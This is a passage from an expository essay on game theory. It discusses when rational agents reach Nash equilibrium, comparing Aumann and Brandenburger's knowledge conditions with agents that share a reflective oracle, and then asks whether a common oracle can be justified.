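| Game | Common belief in rationality alone | Separate reflective oracles | One shared oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Both defect | Both defect | Both defect |
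| Matching Pennies | Any combination of actions | Each plays heads half the time | Each plays heads half the time |
| Coordination game | Any combination of actions | Each follows an equilibrium, perhaps a different one | Both follow the same equilibrium |

The claim that rational players will reach an equilibrium is therefore strongest in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, where causal agents need no oracle. In Matching Pennies, a rational player may choose heads every time, and the players need oracles to produce the equilibrium odds, though they don't have to share one. In the coordination game, two reflective oracles are enough only if their answers agree.

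With three or more players, beliefs about how the others' choices are connected also affect which actions are rationalizable. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, action x pays Charles 3 if Ann goes up, and action z pays him 3 if she goes down. Action y pays him 2 if Ann goes up and Bob goes left, or if Ann goes down and Bob goes right. Each action pays nothing otherwise. If Charles thinks up-left and down-right are equally likely and rules out the other combinations, he expects 2 from y and 1.5 from either x or z.

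But if he thinks Ann and Bob choose independently, y is never his best action. It is worth at most twice the probability of Ann's more likely move, while the better of x and z is worth three times that probability. Separate oracle calls are independent, so an agent with a reflective oracle would never choose y.

### What the players have to know

Aumann and Brandenburger worked out what knowledge, beyond that of the game and one another's rationality, would be enough to lead players to an equilibrium. They begin with the case where each player is rational, knows its own payoffs and knows which strategies the others have chosen. The strategies then form a Nash equilibrium, because each is a best response to the rest. The players don't have to know one another's payoffs, or even that the others are rational.

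Their example involves Rowena and Colin, who each get 2 if both choose C, 1 if both choose D, and nothing if their choices differ. In this framework, knowing something means giving it probability 1. Each knows that the other will choose D, so both rationally choose D, and this pair of choices is an equilibrium.

Yet Rowena thinks there is an even chance that Colin considers her equally likely to choose C or D. With those beliefs, Colin would expect a payoff of 1 from C and only ½ from D, so choosing D would be irrational. Rowena therefore thinks there is an even chance that Colin is irrational. This doesn't affect her choice, because she is certain that he will choose D either way.

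Players who don't know each other's actions need to know more. The theorem for two players assumes that both are rational, and that each knows the other's payoffs, knows that the other is rational, and knows what the other expects them to do. The players' beliefs about each other's actions, read as mixed strategies, then form a Nash equilibrium. To see why, take any action that Colin thinks Rowena might choose. He is certain of her payoffs, her beliefs and her rationality, so this action must be a best response to her beliefs about him. Likewise, any action that she thinks he might choose must be a best response to his beliefs about her.

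With three or more players, Aumann and Brandenburger need two stronger conditions. The players' beliefs about one another's actions must be common knowledge, and the players must have a common prior, meaning that they would all assign the same probabilities if they had the same information. Each player's opponents then hold the same beliefs about that player's actions, and these shared beliefs form an equilibrium. Aumann and Brandenburger show by example that such agreement doesn't guarantee an equilibrium by itself, even when the players also meet conditions like those of the two-player theorem.

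All these conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since players can also reach an equilibrium by accident.

### What the shared oracle supplies

Theorem 4.1 is closest to the simple observation about known strategies, but concerns the odds of each agent's actions instead of definite actions. The agents' programs make them rational, and their lookup tables contain their own payoffs. The shared oracle meets the remaining condition by ensuring that each agent responds to the others' actual odds. The agents don't need a common prior, common knowledge or any information about whether the others are rational. If another program always chose the same action for no reason, an agent with the oracle would still respond to it correctly.

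Oracles X and Y do not meet this condition in the coordination game. They also do not meet the two-player theorem's condition about beliefs, because player 1 is certain that player 2 expects action 1, while player 2 expects action 0.

The observation assumes that rational players know one another's strategies. The theorem adds to it by addressing whether programs can obtain that knowledge even though their own behaviour depends on it. Binmore thought that perfectly rational machines could not. The existence of reflective oracles shows that players can if they may randomise and have access to such an oracle.

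Whether this justifies equilibrium play is more doubtful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that critics of Aumann and Brandenburger's conditions ask how players could know what others will do when everyone is free to choose. A common reply is that the conditions describe the situation after all strategic uncertainty is gone, when a player only has to calculate the best action. An agent with a reflective oracle is in much the same position from the start. Its comparison machine uses the true probabilities of the opponent's actions, so the agent never has to reason about what the opponent expects. The theorem shows how such agents behave, but it can't explain how players without an oracle could learn to predict one another correctly.

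*Rationality and Knowledge in Game Theory*, a survey of this field, concludes that the justifications of Nash equilibrium based on what players know are unsatisfactory, partly because of doubts about the common prior. Agents with a shared oracle don't need a common prior, but the assumption that they share an oracle isn't obviously easier to defend.

### Can we justify a common oracle?

In Fallenstein and colleagues' model, a common oracle is less arbitrary than it seems. If the oracle is part of the laws of physics, all agents use the same one, just as they all obey the same law of gravity. But known physics contains no such oracle, so real players would need a substitute they could compute.

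The substitutes might differ, because there are many reflective oracles and two designers could approximate different ones. That would bring back the problem of X and Y. One possible repair is to find a natural family of oracles in which an agent with any one of them could compute, at least approximately, whatever an agent with another could. It isn't clear that a suitable family exists. Even if it did, the players would still have to agree on which oracle to follow. If player 1 switched to Y to match player 2 while player 2 switched to X to match player 1, they would still be following different oracles.

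A shared oracle also determines which equilibrium is played in every game before the players meet. People who need to coordinate usually talk, bargain or rely on precedent. A realistic model would have to describe such a process, and would probably need substantial assumptions of its own to show that it ends in agreement.

It is also unclear what else a reflective oracle would be useful for. Predicting an equally powerful agent is one case of reasoning about something at least as complex as oneself, and we would expect an agent that does this well to have a general ability that helps with other complex environments. If reflective oracles help only in worlds that contain other users of the oracle, they may be a poor model of that ability. An agent could instead be excellent at science and engineering but hopeless at games, though this seems unlikely.

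Wyeth and colleagues call the assumption of a common oracle critical, but find it hard to justify for people in general. They regard reflective oracles as one possible model of how people with limited computing power stop reasoning about each other's reasoning, as they eventually must. They find a common oracle more plausible in some special cases. For example, an agent that predicts its own behaviour can sensibly use one oracle for its beliefs about both itself and its environment. More speculatively, they suggest that members of the same culture, or the parts of a single mind, might share something like an oracle.

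A common culture can solve a coordination game. Two people from the same town who have lost each other may both go to the station clock because each expects the other to go there. They choose the clock rather than the fountain because they grew up with the same habits. Their rationality doesn't determine this choice, since an equally rational visitor from another town might wait at the fountain.
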